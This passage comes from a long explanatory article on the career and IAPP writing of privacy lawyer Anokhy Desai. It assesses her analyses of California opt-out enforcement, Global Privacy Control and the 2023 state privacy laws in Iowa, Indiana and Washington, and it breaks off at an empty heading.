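# The career and writing of Anokhy Desai, privacy lawyer and former IAPP Westin Fellow

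## Who is Anokhy Desai, and what was her role at the IAPP?

Anokhy Desai is a US privacy lawyer and an associate in the Houston office of the law firm Husch Blackwell. In 2022 and 2023 she held a Westin Fellowship, a one-year research post at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who handle privacy compliance in companies and other organisations. Most of her listed writing dates from this fellowship. She mainly wrote short explanatory pieces about new state privacy laws, how websites track visitors, and the documents that developers publish alongside AI models.

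Desai's title at the IAPP was Westin Fellow. She no longer works there, though the association's website can easily suggest otherwise. Its *Anokhy Desai* page still introduces her as a "recent graduate" of law school, above a long list of her contributions. Newer bylines are more up to date. By June 2026, the byline on *The alignment problem with sale of data*, her white paper about how companies reacted to a California enforcement case, listed her present job, "Associate, Privacy, Cybersecurity and AI, Husch Blackwell". That byline can also mislead, because she wrote the paper as a fellow, years before she took that job. The title "privacy and AI policy analyst" doesn't appear in her IAPP bylines or on the law firm's page about her.

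### The IAPP and its Westin Research Center

The IAPP is a not-for-profit founded in 2000. Its mission, according to the IAPP's *The International Association of Privacy Professionals*, is to "define, support and improve the privacy profession globally". It trains, examines and certifies privacy staff, runs more than 160 local chapters called KnowledgeNets, and publishes news and research, much of it only for paying members. Its field has grown with its members' jobs. The IAPP's *Privacy Notice* now describes members as people who work in AI governance and "digital responsibility" as well as in privacy.

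The Westin Research Center is the IAPP's research arm. Its staff track privacy bills in state legislatures and explain new laws in charts, summaries and articles for compliance officers. It is named after Alan Westin, whom the IAPP describes as a foundational scholar of privacy. According to the IAPP's *Westin Fellowship program*, fellows are early-career professionals who spend a year on research for IAPP publications and may present their work at its events. The IAPP lists Desai and Amy Olivero as the fellows for 2022–2023, but does not give the months when Desai's fellowship began and ended.

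The IAPP usually seems to take two fellows a year. *UNC School of Law's First Carolina Law Student Receives Prestigious Privacy Fellowship (2026)* reports that the association picks two from a national pool of law students and practising attorneys, and that the school's own student will spend the year in the Washington office tracking state privacy bills and analysing AI governance. Desai was in an earlier intake, but her work fits that description fairly well. The fellowship can also lead to a permanent job at the association. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, a fellow in 2016–2017, now runs the IAPP's Washington office and has written with Desai.

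The IAPP's stated neutrality on policy limits how far readers can take her articles as her own opinions. Above Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column *A view from DC* (2026), its editors state that "The IAPP is policy neutral" and that it publishes opinion pieces so members can hear a broad range of views. Research staff at such an organization write to tell members what a law requires and what regulators seem likely to do, so a fellow's description of a statute as narrow is weak evidence that she wants a broader one.

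However, the note is from 2026, and the IAPP may have put things differently during her fellowship. Desai's articles also contain judgements. *Is GPC the new 'do not track'?*, about a browser signal that tells websites not to sell the user's data, concludes that privacy professionals "would be wise to understand and consider its implementation". But that is advice about practice, and a lawyer who thought the signal a bad idea could also give it. The nearest thing to a policy position in her IAPP profile is "the need for a comprehensive federal data privacy law", which is listed among the topics of her law-school research, which she did before the fellowship.

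### Education and certifications

Before law school, Desai worked in cybersecurity consulting and information management, according to the IAPP, which doesn't name her employers or give dates. She then earned her law degree at the University of Pittsburgh School of Law, where she was lead executive editor of the *Pittsburgh Journal of Technology Law & Policy*, a student-produced journal that has covered information privacy and other technology subjects since its first issue in 2000.

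During law school she also completed a master's degree in information security policy and management at Carnegie Mellon University. Her student research covered election privacy and surveillance through cookies, and she wrote about privacy for local and state bar associations. So she was already interested in online tracking, the subject of her best-developed IAPP work, when she joined the organization.

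Her bylines carry a string of letters after her name, all of them credentials that the IAPP itself awards. In December 2022, during the fellowship, she listed two:

- CIPP/US (Certified Information Privacy Professional, United States) attests knowledge of American privacy law. The IAPP offers the CIPP in regional versions.
- CIPT (Certified Information Privacy Technologist) covers privacy in the design and running of technology.

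Her IAPP profile also lists the CIPM (Certified Information Privacy Manager), which the IAPP aims at people who manage a privacy programme day to day. By the spring of 2024 she also had the CIPP/E and CIPP/C, the European and Canadian versions of the legal certificate, and the FIP (Fellow of Information Privacy), which the IAPP describes as recognising "advanced knowledge and issue-spotting skills". Her bylines do not list the AIGP, the IAPP's certification for people who oversee AI systems.

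Practising law requires admission to a bar, which none of these credentials provides. Desai is admitted in Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Husch Blackwell's *Anokhy Desai* page.

### After the fellowship

The public record of her jobs is thinner from this point. *Unpacking FISA Section 702 reauthorization*, which the IAPP published in spring 2024, identifies her as an Internet Law & Policy Foundry Fellow and no longer gives her an IAPP role. The notes to the Foundry's podcast, *Tech Policy Grind*, describe it as a collaborative organisation for internet law and policy professionals. Its fellowship seems to be something people do alongside a job. A disclaimer in the Foundry's *Fellow Highlights* states that the two people on that episode, who were discussing one of them's work at the Foundry, take part "voluntarily and in their personal capacities". If the same was true of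 Desai, her title doesn't show who employed her in 2024.

A March 2026 byline describes her as "Privacy Counsel", a common title for a lawyer who advises on data protection, but lists no employer. Neither the IAPP nor Husch Blackwell names an employer for the years between her fellowship and her time at the firm.

In April 2026, Husch Blackwell's page said that she had "recently joined" and that a full biography would follow. Given this and the March byline, she probably started in early 2026, although websites can be slow to update and she could have moved somewhat earlier. The firm listed her under its intellectual property service and under the manufacturing, technology and transportation industries. Her June 2026 IAPP byline instead places her in privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The two are compatible, since law firms often put privacy lawyers in a larger department. Husch Blackwell's *Data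 Privacy & Cybersecurity* describes that practice as advising clients on compliance, preparing them for security incidents and responding when they suspect a breach.

### State privacy laws and the IAPP's tracker

American states write their own privacy laws because Congress has not passed a general one. Federal privacy statutes cover particular sectors, such as hospitals and health insurers, banks, and online services that collect data from young children. A shoe shop's customer list mostly falls outside them. In 2022, the year Desai joined the IAPP, a House committee approved a general bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, but the full House never voted on it. One point of dispute was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, which California strongly opposed. California had passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018. Other states followed,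 and Iowa became the sixth in 2023. Lawyers at Desai's present firm call the result a "national patchwork of state laws" in a post on Husch Blackwell's *Erik Dullea* page about the Massachusetts Senate's unanimous vote for a state privacy bill.

A comprehensive state privacy law, which governs personal data across most industries, usually begins with a size test. Desai summarised California's test as of 2022. It covered for-profit companies that had at least $25 million in annual revenue, held data on at least 50,000 Californian consumers, households or devices, or made more than half their revenue from selling personal data. (California has since raised the 50,000 to 100,000 and stopped counting devices.) Most of these laws then separate the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. If a shoe shop hires a mailing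 firm, the shop is the controller and the mailing firm is the processor, which California calls a "service provider". Residents can typically ask the controller for a copy of their data, have it deleted and opt out of its sale, and in most states they can have it corrected. The controller must publish a privacy notice and, in many states, assess risky uses in writing and get consent before using sensitive data such as health information. State attorneys general do most of the enforcement. Few of these laws include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over violations, and California's is largely confined to data breaches.

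The IAPP's *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker* makes it easier to compare dozens of comprehensive state privacy bills. The latest edition, by David Botero, a current Westin Fellow, consists of a chart, a map and a directory of the states with enacted laws. The chart has a column for each of fourteen provisions that commonly appear in comprehensive laws, grouped into consumer rights and business obligations. The IAPP puts an X in the column for each provision a bill contains. The tracker excludes bills that cover only one industry or one kind of data, so an important state privacy law may not appear on the map.

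The tracker should not count as Desai's work without an edition that names her. The IAPP names only Botero on the current edition, and Desai's profile does not list the tracker among her contributions. Fellows have maintained it before, and the conference biography *Taylor Lively* credits it to a fellow from the year before Desai's. Desai and Olivero may each have helped with it in 2022 or 2023.

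### The range of her contributions

That list has 21 entries. Four are talks at online chapter events, including a roundtable of chief privacy officers and a December 2022 session on security incidents over the holidays. Of the other 17, the largest group deals with American state law and online tracking. It includes analyses of new statutes in Iowa, Indiana and Washington, an article on the duty of care in state privacy laws, advice for mobile apps facing scrutiny in California, and the pieces on cookies, data sales and browser signals. Two entries concern AI: an explainer on model cards (short documents that set out an AI model's uses and limits) and notes from a Federal Trade Commission roundtable on generative AI and the creative economy. The rest cover children's privacy, digital health data, privacy harm, the training of new privacy and security staff, the European Union, and surveillance.

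The surveillance article is the furthest from her usual subjects. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and the government needs no separate order for each person it targets. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an expiry date and has set a new one at every renewal. On 20 April 2024, it renewed the section for two years.

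Desai and Zweifel-Keegan explained the renewal for IAPP members, probably in the article that her profile lists as "FISA Section 702's Reauthorization Era". The IAPP reports that they found "very few changes to the text" but thought those changes noteworthy. Both points seem right. One amendment was only a few lines long, but it widened the class of companies that the government can order to help, which drew some of the strongest objections to the bill. The subject also matters to corporate privacy staff, because in 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data from Europe to the United States, and surveillance under Section 702 was a large part of its reasoning.

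Her two European entries are reference material. "Key dates for EU initiatives" appears from its title to be a calendar. The other is a chart on NIS2, the EU directive that sets common cybersecurity rules for organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. These organisations must warn the authorities of any serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. According to the IAPP, the chart covers the directive's main changes, requirements, penalties and upcoming dates. It is part of a series of briefs on recent EU data laws, each of which sets out a law's aims, scope, main duties and enforcement.

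It is hard to tell how much of the current chart is hers. Her profile lists it among her work from late 2023, but the version now on the site, IAPP's *EU NIS2 Directive* (2024), is dated October 2024 and lists no contributors. Member states had to write the directive into national law by that month.

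## What did she find about data sales and browser opt-outs in California?

Desai wrote her two main pieces on data sales in response to the first enforcement action under the CCPA, a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in August 2022. That October she published *Is GPC the new 'do not track'?*, about the browser signal that Sephora had allegedly ignored. Her white paper, *The alignment problem with sale of data*, followed in December. The companies interviewed for it knew what an opt-out should do, but their main difficulty was getting their own systems and their vendors' systems to carry it out.

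### The Sephora settlement

Sephora came to the state's attention through a June 2021 sweep that checked whether large retailers kept selling data about visitors who had turned on Global Privacy Control (GPC). According to JD Supra's *California Attorney General’s First CCPA Settlement Sends Strong “Signals”*, the complaint alleged that Sephora "completely ignored" the signal. Sephora had 30 days to fix the problem without penalty, a grace period that the CCPA allowed until the end of 2022, but the California Attorney General alleged that it failed to do so.

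Like many online shops, Sephora let other companies put tracking software on its website and in its app. Those companies could see whether a shopper used a MacBook or a Dell, which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins she put in her basket, and her precise location. They could use this data to build profiles of shoppers, and Sephora got better-targeted advertising in return for providing it. The attorney general called this exchange a sale and alleged that Sephora had not told customers about it or let them opt out.

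The Superior Court of California's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022) required Sephora to process opt-outs sent through GPC and, if it kept selling personal data, to say so clearly. For two years, Sephora also had to report on its tests of the opt-out, any errors it found, and every company that received customers' data. If a recipient was not a service provider, Sephora could offer customers an opt-out, sign a contract making the recipient one, or stop sending the data.

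Sephora admitted no liability, and the judge approved the terms without a trial, so no court ruled on the attorney general's reading of "sale" in this case. Other companies still had to take that reading seriously, because he could bring the same claim against them.

### When a transfer counts as a sale

The CCPA, as quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, defines a sale as disclosing personal data to another business "for monetary or other valuable consideration". A transfer to a service provider is generally not a sale, provided the contract limits what the provider may do with the data.

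The shoe shop from the earlier example installs a tracker from an analytics firm, which receives a record of every page each visitor opens. The firm charges nothing and sends the shop a weekly traffic report. If the firm may also use the records to help its other clients target advertising, it is a third party, and the free report is something of value. In that case, the shop has sold its visitors' data even though it received no money, and it must disclose the sale and let visitors opt out.

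Now suppose the contract lets the firm use the records only to write the shop's reports. The tracker collects the same records and sends them to the same place, but the firm is a service provider and no sale takes place. (In Iowa, which counts only exchanges for money, neither version would be a sale.)

The state's case against Sephora relied on this distinction. According to the legal blog network LexBlog, the complaint treated all the transactions as sales because Sephora did not have valid service provider contracts with each of the companies. Since January 2023, California has also let residents opt out of "sharing", which covers disclosures for advertising based on people's activity across sites, whether or not anyone pays, so advertisers have less to gain from arguing about what counts as payment.

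### How Global Privacy Control works

GPC saves people from opting out on each website separately. The user turns it on in a browser or browser extension, and the browser then adds a short line to every page request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining opt-out signal*, explains that this line is "Sec-GPC" with the value 1 and that scripts on the page can read the same setting. Desai wrote that a site that sells data can treat the 1 as a click on its existing "do not sell" link.

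The site then has to act on the signal. It can tag the visitor's account or IP address, and it has to pass the opt-out on to the advertising companies it works with, because the browser's signal reaches only the first server. When Desai wrote, sites did this with a four-character code called the US privacy string. The code 1YNN meant that the visitor had received notice and had not opted out. The third character recorded the opt-out, so the code for a visitor with GPC switched on would be 1YYN. Rijo reports that the advertising industry's standards body retired the string in January 2024 in favour of a longer format with separate fields for different states, so this part of Desai's explanation is out of date.

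Desai rated GPC above ordinary cookie banners because, she wrote, it "honors the user's choice before the site loads". This overstates what GPC does, because the browser sends the choice with the page request, but the site's operator decides whether to hold back trackers. In December 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) was still proposing a rule to make businesses honour the signal before they deploy trackers that sell or share data (CalPrivacy, 2026).

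### Why "do not track" failed

Browsers had already tried a very similar one-line signal called Do Not Track, which dates from 2009. By 2012, Firefox, Internet Explorer, Safari, Opera and Chrome all supported it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, endorsed the idea but never made websites comply. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, convened a working group to settle the details. Advertising companies lost interest in negotiating, websites never agreed on how to respond, and the consortium disbanded the group in 2019. California required websites to disclose whether they responded to the signal, and most added a sentence to their privacy notices saying that they did not.

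Desai gave two reasons to expect better results from GPC, the first of which was enforcement. California had just penalised a company for ignoring the signal, and Colorado and Connecticut had passed laws that would require businesses to recognise such signals from 2024 and 2025 respectively. She thought California's example might lead to more enforcement in other states.

Her second reason, which she called recognition, was mostly about publishers' incentives. She quoted Robin Berjon, then a vice president at the *New York Times*, on the link between privacy and readers' trust. Publishers could still earn money from contextual advertising, which matches ads to the page rather than the reader's history. Supporting GPC would cost many of them little, since any site with a "do not sell" link already had a system for handling opt-outs.

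The enforcement argument is much stronger than the other. Publishers could also have sold contextual advertising under Do Not Track, but few chose to give up tracking for it. Desai answered that the public had since become more aware of tracking and more loyal to businesses that respect privacy, but she gave no figures for either claim.

Neither Chrome nor Safari supported the GPC signal, so most people would have had to switch browsers or install an extension to use it. Desai called this a reason "to remain cautious about the GPC's success".

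### What companies told her about "sale"

The "alignment" in the white paper's title refers to the lack of agreement among companies, industries and state laws about what counts as a data sale and how to handle one. The IAPP interviewed privacy professionals in ten industries for the paper, and Desai sorted their answers into technical, legal and business problems.

She does not name the participants or say how many there were, how the IAPP chose them or what it asked them. The sample was probably small, since the same few people, such as a retail privacy professional and a lawyer in fraud prevention, keep reappearing. These gaps matter most where she reports that everyone agreed. For instance, all the respondents said that their organisations had met the CCPA's notice requirements since the law passed, but people rarely tell a professional association's researcher that their employer has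 been breaking the law. The paper is good evidence of the kinds of problem companies had, but it can't reliably show how common each one was.

A lawyer in advertising technology said that most products on the market recorded an opt-out by placing a "do not sell" cookie in the user's browser. Clearing cookies therefore erased the opt-out, so someone who did this to avoid tracking would lose the protection they had asked for and would have to keep checking that it was still there. Desai notes that this may fall short of California's requirements. GPC avoids part of the problem, because the browser sends the signal again on the next visit. But it does not by itself affect data that other companies already hold, and two interviewees said that nobody had found a general way to tell those companies about an opt-out. Some organisations found opt-outs so hard to process that they treated them as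 requests to delete the data.

On the legal side, every respondent was reviewing or updating contracts. They said unanimously that turning vendors into service providers would take little or no time, as most vendors had already agreed to it. Yet three lawyers also described difficulties with vendors that had more bargaining power. A partner at a privacy law firm said some would resist because a vendor may earn more from reusing a client's data than from the client's business. Both accounts can be true if most vendors agree easily and a few important ones don't, although the word "unanimously" makes the second group easy to miss.

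The retail professional disagreed that Sephora had violated anyone's privacy, saying the case was "just about a compliance error" and contrasting it with an FTC case against Kochava, a company that sells location data. This view is hard to accept because the CCPA gives people a right to stop the sale of their data, and a company that ignores their requests denies them that right, even if the technical cause is mundane.

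The business problems were mostly about money and staff time. One interviewee at a Fortune 500 company said keeping up with new rules could take more than a year's privacy budget. An in-house lawyer saved money by adapting contract terms the company already used for European law. Another lawyer complained of giving up a business advantage to comply while competitors broke the rules without penalty. Some companies were waiting to see what others in their industry decided was "good enough".

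### The fraud-prevention gap

Companies that detect fraud complained that aggregated or anonymous data would be of little use to them. They need exact dates, times and places to find patterns across many clients' transactions, such as one stolen card used at several shops.

The CPRA, however, generally forbids a service provider from combining data from different clients. It makes an exception for business purposes to be defined by regulation, but the draft regulations of late 2022 did not clearly list any. A fraud-detection firm therefore could not be sure that it still counted as a service provider if it compared one shop's transactions with another's. If it no longer counted as one, the shops might be selling it their customers' data, and a fraudster could in principle opt out. The law firm partner and the fraud-prevention lawyer both wanted the gap closed. Desai reports their view without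 disputing it, and the statutory text she quotes supports it.

Her interviewees disagreed about whether California should change the definition of "sale". One group did not feel strongly and accepted that the law aimed to protect consumers broadly. The other wanted the statute to separate "selling" from "sharing" and specify which activities counted as each. Lawyers in this second group mainly wanted something easier to explain to executives who knew little about privacy.

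Desai did not take a side. She recommended that organisations share their problems and interpretations more openly with each other so that industries could develop consistent practices. That would help with problems such as the disappearing cookie, but less with companies that prefer a convenient reading of the law, because they could just as easily agree on a low standard.

### How her expectations have held up

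California has enforced opt-outs much as Desai expected. The law firm Lowenstein (2026) reports that by February 2026 the attorney general had reached seven CCPA settlements, and that their focus had moved from whether a company offered an opt-out to whether it worked. Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney* reports that Disney agreed that month to pay $2.75 million, then the largest CCPA penalty. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, Disney had applied the GPC opt-out signal only to the device that sent it, even when the user was logged in to an account used on several devices.

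CalPrivacy, which the CPRA created as a second enforcer, has since pursued similar failures. In November 2026 FedEx agreed to pay $2.975 million. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the company had falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal data, and had failed to honour opt-out signals. Sephora had faced much the same allegations four years earlier. The same month, *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) described a $910,986 settlement with the vehicle maker Polaris, whose "Decline All" button triggered a Meta tracker.

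These cases count against Desai's view that GPC would be cheap to support. In November 2026 the car-rental company Hertz agreed to a $1.55 million fine. It must now test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile platforms and review each new tracker before adding it, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Detecting the signal is easy, but keeping track of everything on a large website that should respond to it is expensive, as her interviewees had suggested two months after her article.

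There has been less enforcement in other states. In September 2025, Colorado and Connecticut joined California in a sweep of businesses that seemed to ignore GPC, and the Polaris investigation also led to Minnesota's first enforcement action under its privacy law. But most complaints to Minnesota and Connecticut were about deleting data, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. Complaints probably understate how often websites ignore GPC, since few people can tell when it happens.

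More states have at least adopted the requirement. Clym's *New browser privacy settings are coming in 2027. Will websites listen?* (2026) puts the number at twelve. Clym sells compliance software and so benefits from a high count, but the figure looks right. The twelve are most likely California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon and Texas.

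Desai's worry about Chrome and Safari is also close to being out of date, mainly because of a new California law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill in 2024 but signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025. The act will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. In October, Marteklas (2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale*) reported that Microsoft had begun adding one to Edge. A test version of Safari also has one, but users must find a checkbox in the advanced settings (Heer, 2026, *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*). Google is adding a setting to Chrome too, but it will probably appear only where the law requires it (Cubbins, 2026, *Chrome’s GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*). If so, California's law may not help Chrome users across the country.

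Wider browser support won't help much if the companies receiving the opt-out signal ignore it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining GPC* that a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases. How serious this is depends on what the auditors counted, because a tracker can still load while the company behind it restricts its use of the data.

Apps are a larger gap because the Opt Me Out Act applies only to browsers, so people must still opt out of most apps one at a time. The bill that Newsom vetoed would have covered mobile operating systems. Desai wrote separately about the scrutiny of apps in California, which continues. Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million over an opt-out in its app that the attorney general considered too "cumbersome", according to Law360's *Calif. AG Hits Lyft With $1.8M Fine For Opt-Out 'Barrier'*.

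## How did she read the new state privacy laws of 2023?

In *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025*, Fazlioglu (2025) counts seven states that passed comprehensive privacy laws in 2023, more than in all earlier years combined. Desai analysed the first two, Iowa's and Indiana's, soon after they passed, along with a narrower health data law in Washington state. She went through the Iowa and Indiana statutes in the same order (who must comply, exemptions, residents' rights, companies' duties, enforcement) and noted at each clause which earlier states had the same rule.

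This suits readers who already run a compliance programme, because a company that follows Virginia's law mostly wants to know what Indiana does differently. But a clause gets much the same short treatment whether it affects every online shopper or, like one exemption in Indiana, a few riverboat casinos that use facial recognition.

### Iowa

In her article for the IAPP, Desai dates the Iowa law to 29 March 2023, while law firms date the governor's signature to 28 March. The difference has no practical consequence because the law did not take effect until 1 January 2025.

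The law applies to a business that handles the personal data of at least 100,000 Iowans in a year, or at least 25,000 if the business makes more than half its gross revenue from selling personal data. A furniture chain with $300 million in revenue and records on 90,000 Iowans, none of which it sells, does not have to comply. A coupon app with $2 million in revenue and records on 30,000 Iowans must comply if $1.2 million of that revenue comes from selling personal data.

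Iowa has no separate revenue test, whereas California's would cover a chain of that size if it did business there. Desai also points out that 100,000 people is about 3% of Iowa's population. In California the same number is roughly 0.25%, so the same threshold exempts many more local firms in Iowa.

Iowans can see their data, get a portable copy, delete what they supplied and opt out of its sale. They have no right to correct it or to opt out of profiling. Iowa's statute requires companies to explain how a consumer can exercise "the right to opt out" of targeted advertising, but its list of consumer rights does not include that right. Desai called this "peculiar" and did not elaborate.

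Iowa's right to opt out of sales is also narrow. It does not cover pseudonymous data, which nobody can tie to a person without extra information stored separately. Much online advertising uses device identifiers instead of names, so a company could argue that the opt-out does not apply to them. The opt-out also would not cover trades of data for services, such as Sephora's, because Iowa does not count them as sales.

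The state attorney general alone can enforce the law and must first give a company 90 days to fix the problem. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $7,500 per violation. If each ignored opt-out request counts as one violation, such a company could face penalties of up to $7.5 million for ignoring a thousand requests.

Desai concluded that Iowa "sets a new precedent" for states whose earlier bills had failed over costs to business. It was less new than she suggested, because Utah had passed a similarly light law a year before, also without a right to correct data or a duty to assess risks. Iowa's law was somewhat lighter still, mainly because of its longer grace period and weaker opt-outs.

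### Indiana

Indiana's governor signed a law with the same size thresholds and the same maximum penalty on 1 May 2023. In IAPP's *Indiana governor signs a comprehensive privacy act into law*, Desai told companies that already followed Virginia's law to expect little extra work. Lawyers at Wyrick Robbins, in *Privacy at the Crossroads of America*, read it the same way, as a "middle of the road" law closest to Virginia's. Her two articles show how far it differs from Iowa's:

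| | Iowa | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | No right | Yes, for data the consumer supplied |
| Opting out | Sale | Sale, targeted advertising and profiling |
| Sensitive data, such as a diagnosis | Notice and a chance to opt out | Consent first |
| Written risk assessments | None | Required for data sales, targeted advertising, sensitive data and other risky uses |
| Time to answer a request | 90 days, plus 45 if needed | 45 days, plus 45 if needed |
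| Time to fix a violation | 90 days | 30 days |
| In force | January 2025 | January 2026 |

Desai noticed that Indiana, unlike any other state, lets a company answer a request for access with a "representative summary" instead of the data itself. She did not point out that someone who sees only a summary may have trouble finding the errors that the law entitles them to correct.

The two articles contradict each other on whether Iowa gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions. Desai wrote in the first that it does not, and in the second that it gives a partial right because its law defines "processing" to include automated operations. The first reading is better, because a definition of processing determines which activities the law covers but does not by itself give anyone a right to refuse them. ITIF's *The State of Privacy* (2026), a comparison of 21 state laws by a think tank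 that favours lighter regulation, also finds no specific limits on automated decisions in Iowa.

### Washington's health data law

Washington still has no comprehensive privacy law. Its My Health My Data Act, signed in April 2023, covers only health data, but it is much stricter than the Iowa and Indiana laws. Desai and Amy Olivero, the other Westin Fellow that year, explained the act in IAPP's *Washington's My Health, My Data Act* (2023).

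Washington legislators wrote the act partly in response to *Dobbs*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally does not apply to shops, search engines or period-tracking apps. Washington's act covers them by defining health data broadly, as anything linkable to a person that identifies their "past, present or future physical or mental health status". That includes medicine purchases, bodily measurements, a location that suggests someone was seeking care, and inferences drawn from non-health data.

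Suppose an online shop sells a customer prenatal vitamins. The order probably counts as health data, since it suggests a pregnancy. The shop can record it without asking, because it needs the record to fill the order. To share the order with another company for advertising, the shop needs the customer's consent, separate from any consent to collect the data. To sell it, the shop needs the customer to sign and date a document that names the buyer, describes the data and explains the purpose of the sale. The shop cannot refuse to serve customers who do not sign. Few advertising businesses could get such a document from every visitor, so the rule nearly bans the sale of health data.

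The act also restricts geofencing, or drawing a virtual boundary around a place and detecting the phones that cross it. Nobody may set up a geofence within 2,000 feet of a site offering in-person health care in order to track patients, collect their health data or send them health-related advertisements.

The act applies to businesses of any size and protects anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington. It defines "collect" to include almost any processing. Desai and Olivero quote Mike Hintze, a privacy lawyer, on the large cloud companies with headquarters and data centres in the state. The act might cover a Texan's fitness records because they are on a server in Washington. Desai also discussed the act's reach and the risk of lawsuits with Hintze and his colleague Felicity Slater in a recorded panel, *The sweeping scope of Washington’s My Health, My Data Act*.

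That risk comes from the private right of action, which neither Iowa nor Indiana offers. People can sue under Washington's general consumer protection statute for up to triple damages, subject to a cap. But Desai and Olivero warned that a plaintiff must prove the violation caused an injury to their "business or property". They contrasted this with Illinois's biometric privacy law, which sets fixed damages and has produced a great many lawsuits.

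### The problem of proving harm

Desai wrote about that obstacle in June 2023 in IAPP's *What's harm got to do with it*. Her co-author was probably Joe Jones, the association's research director. IAPP's *Joe Jones* describes his earlier work for the British government, which would explain why the piece covers European and British cases.

The article compares when EU and British courts compensate people for misuse of their data. In the EU case, Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess residents' political leanings and sold the results. One man sued for €1,000. The EU's highest court ruled that a breach of the law entitles a person to compensation only if it harmed them, though the harm need not be financial or serious. Britain's Supreme Court had been stricter in *Lloyd v. Google* in 2021, refusing compensation for a breach that caused neither material damage nor distress. Desai's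 closing summary, that British claimants must prove "material and tangible damage", is too strong, because distress can also qualify.

Her main American example is the FTC's case against Kochava, the location-data company that the retail professional in her white paper had contrasted with Sephora. The judge accepted that selling data on people's movements raised real privacy concerns, but dismissed the first complaint because the agency had not shown a substantial injury. The article then wrongly cites an older FTC case, against the laboratory LabMD, as a similar result. The appeals court in that case assumed that the company had caused an injury, and threw out the FTC's order because it was too vague. An FTC administrative judge had earlier found too little proof of harm.

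The article also says that Washington's act "sidesteps" the harm problem by letting individuals sue. This conflicts with what Desai and Olivero wrote two months earlier, and the earlier account is more accurate. If a data broker sells a record of a woman's clinic visits, most people would say she was harmed, but she may have lost no money or property. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, argue that this is a general weakness of American privacy law. Courts often demand proof of harm even where the legislature did not require it.

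Events in Washington so far fit the more cautious account. The act's main provisions took effect in March 2024, but the first private suit, *Maxwell v. Amazon*, came only in February 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in Keller Rohrback's *Amazon SDK Consumer Data Collection Litigation* that Amazon gave app developers a software kit that secretly sent users' locations to Amazon from apps such as the Weather Channel. Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Amazon Faces Lawsuit Under Washington's My Health My Data Privacy Law*, doubts that this was health data, since the complaint does not allege that Amazon identified clinics or other sensitive places. In May 2025, according to Law360's *Maxwell et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, lawyers were still awaiting the first court ruling on how far the act reaches, which gave other plaintiffs a reason to hold back.

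### Do these laws add up to a duty of care?

Later in 2023, when there were twelve state laws, Desai made a broader claim about them. In an article for the IAPP, she and Sam Castic argued that the laws' requirements together "impose a duty of care on companies when processing personal data". Castic was a partner at Hintze Law and had run privacy teams at two large companies.

They distinguish this from a duty of loyalty, an idea that the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog borrowed from the rules for company directors and trustees. A loyal company would use personal data only in ways that serve the person's interests. A budgeting app may be careful enough to secure its data well, assess the risks and honour every opt-out, but it would still be disloyal if it sold a list of its most indebted users to a payday lender. Desai and Castic found no state law that went as far as a duty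 of loyalty, though the failed federal bill of 2022 had a section with that name.

For the duty of care, they list seven kinds of requirement:

- written risk assessments
- limits on manipulative design
- collecting no more data than necessary
- contracts with vendors and checks on them
- consents and opt-outs
- standards for treating data as anonymous
- security safeguards

A lawyer drafting a privacy notice cannot meet the new requirements alone. Colorado's rules require risk assessments to involve "all relevant internal actors", and California's rules may make a business liable for a vendor's violations if it never uses its right to audit that vendor. Desai and Castic conclude that companies need a programme that includes engineers, designers and purchasing staff.

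No state has all seven items on the list at full strength. Desai and Castic are careful to write "many of the laws" or "most of the laws", but their conclusion is about the laws collectively, and only those who do business across the country are subject to them collectively. A firm that operates only in Iowa has to secure its data and sign contracts with its vendors, but it doesn't have to assess risks in writing, which is the item that looks most like taking care.

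An ordinary duty of care is also owed to another person, so a cyclist hit by a careless driver can sue the driver. Most state privacy laws give no such right to a person whose data a company mishandles. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and the attorney general may never hear of a violation or may choose not to act on it.

The best reply is that a duty can be real even if only the state enforces it. Colorado's statute calls its security requirement a "duty of care" but gives individuals no right to sue. Tennessee's law goes further by giving companies a defence if their privacy programme follows a recognised framework, much as a defendant in a negligence case can point to accepted good practice. A right to sue would not always help much anyway, because courts often dismiss privacy claims for lack of harm.

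This reply partly supports the argument, because for a national company that builds one programme to satisfy every state, "duty of care" is a reasonable name for what the strictest laws demand. But the term overstates what companies owe to the people in their databases. In *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, Wilson and Reid use a plainer label for the state approach, a "Rights/Obligations Model", and contrast it with proposals to make companies act as fiduciaries.

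### What other states did next

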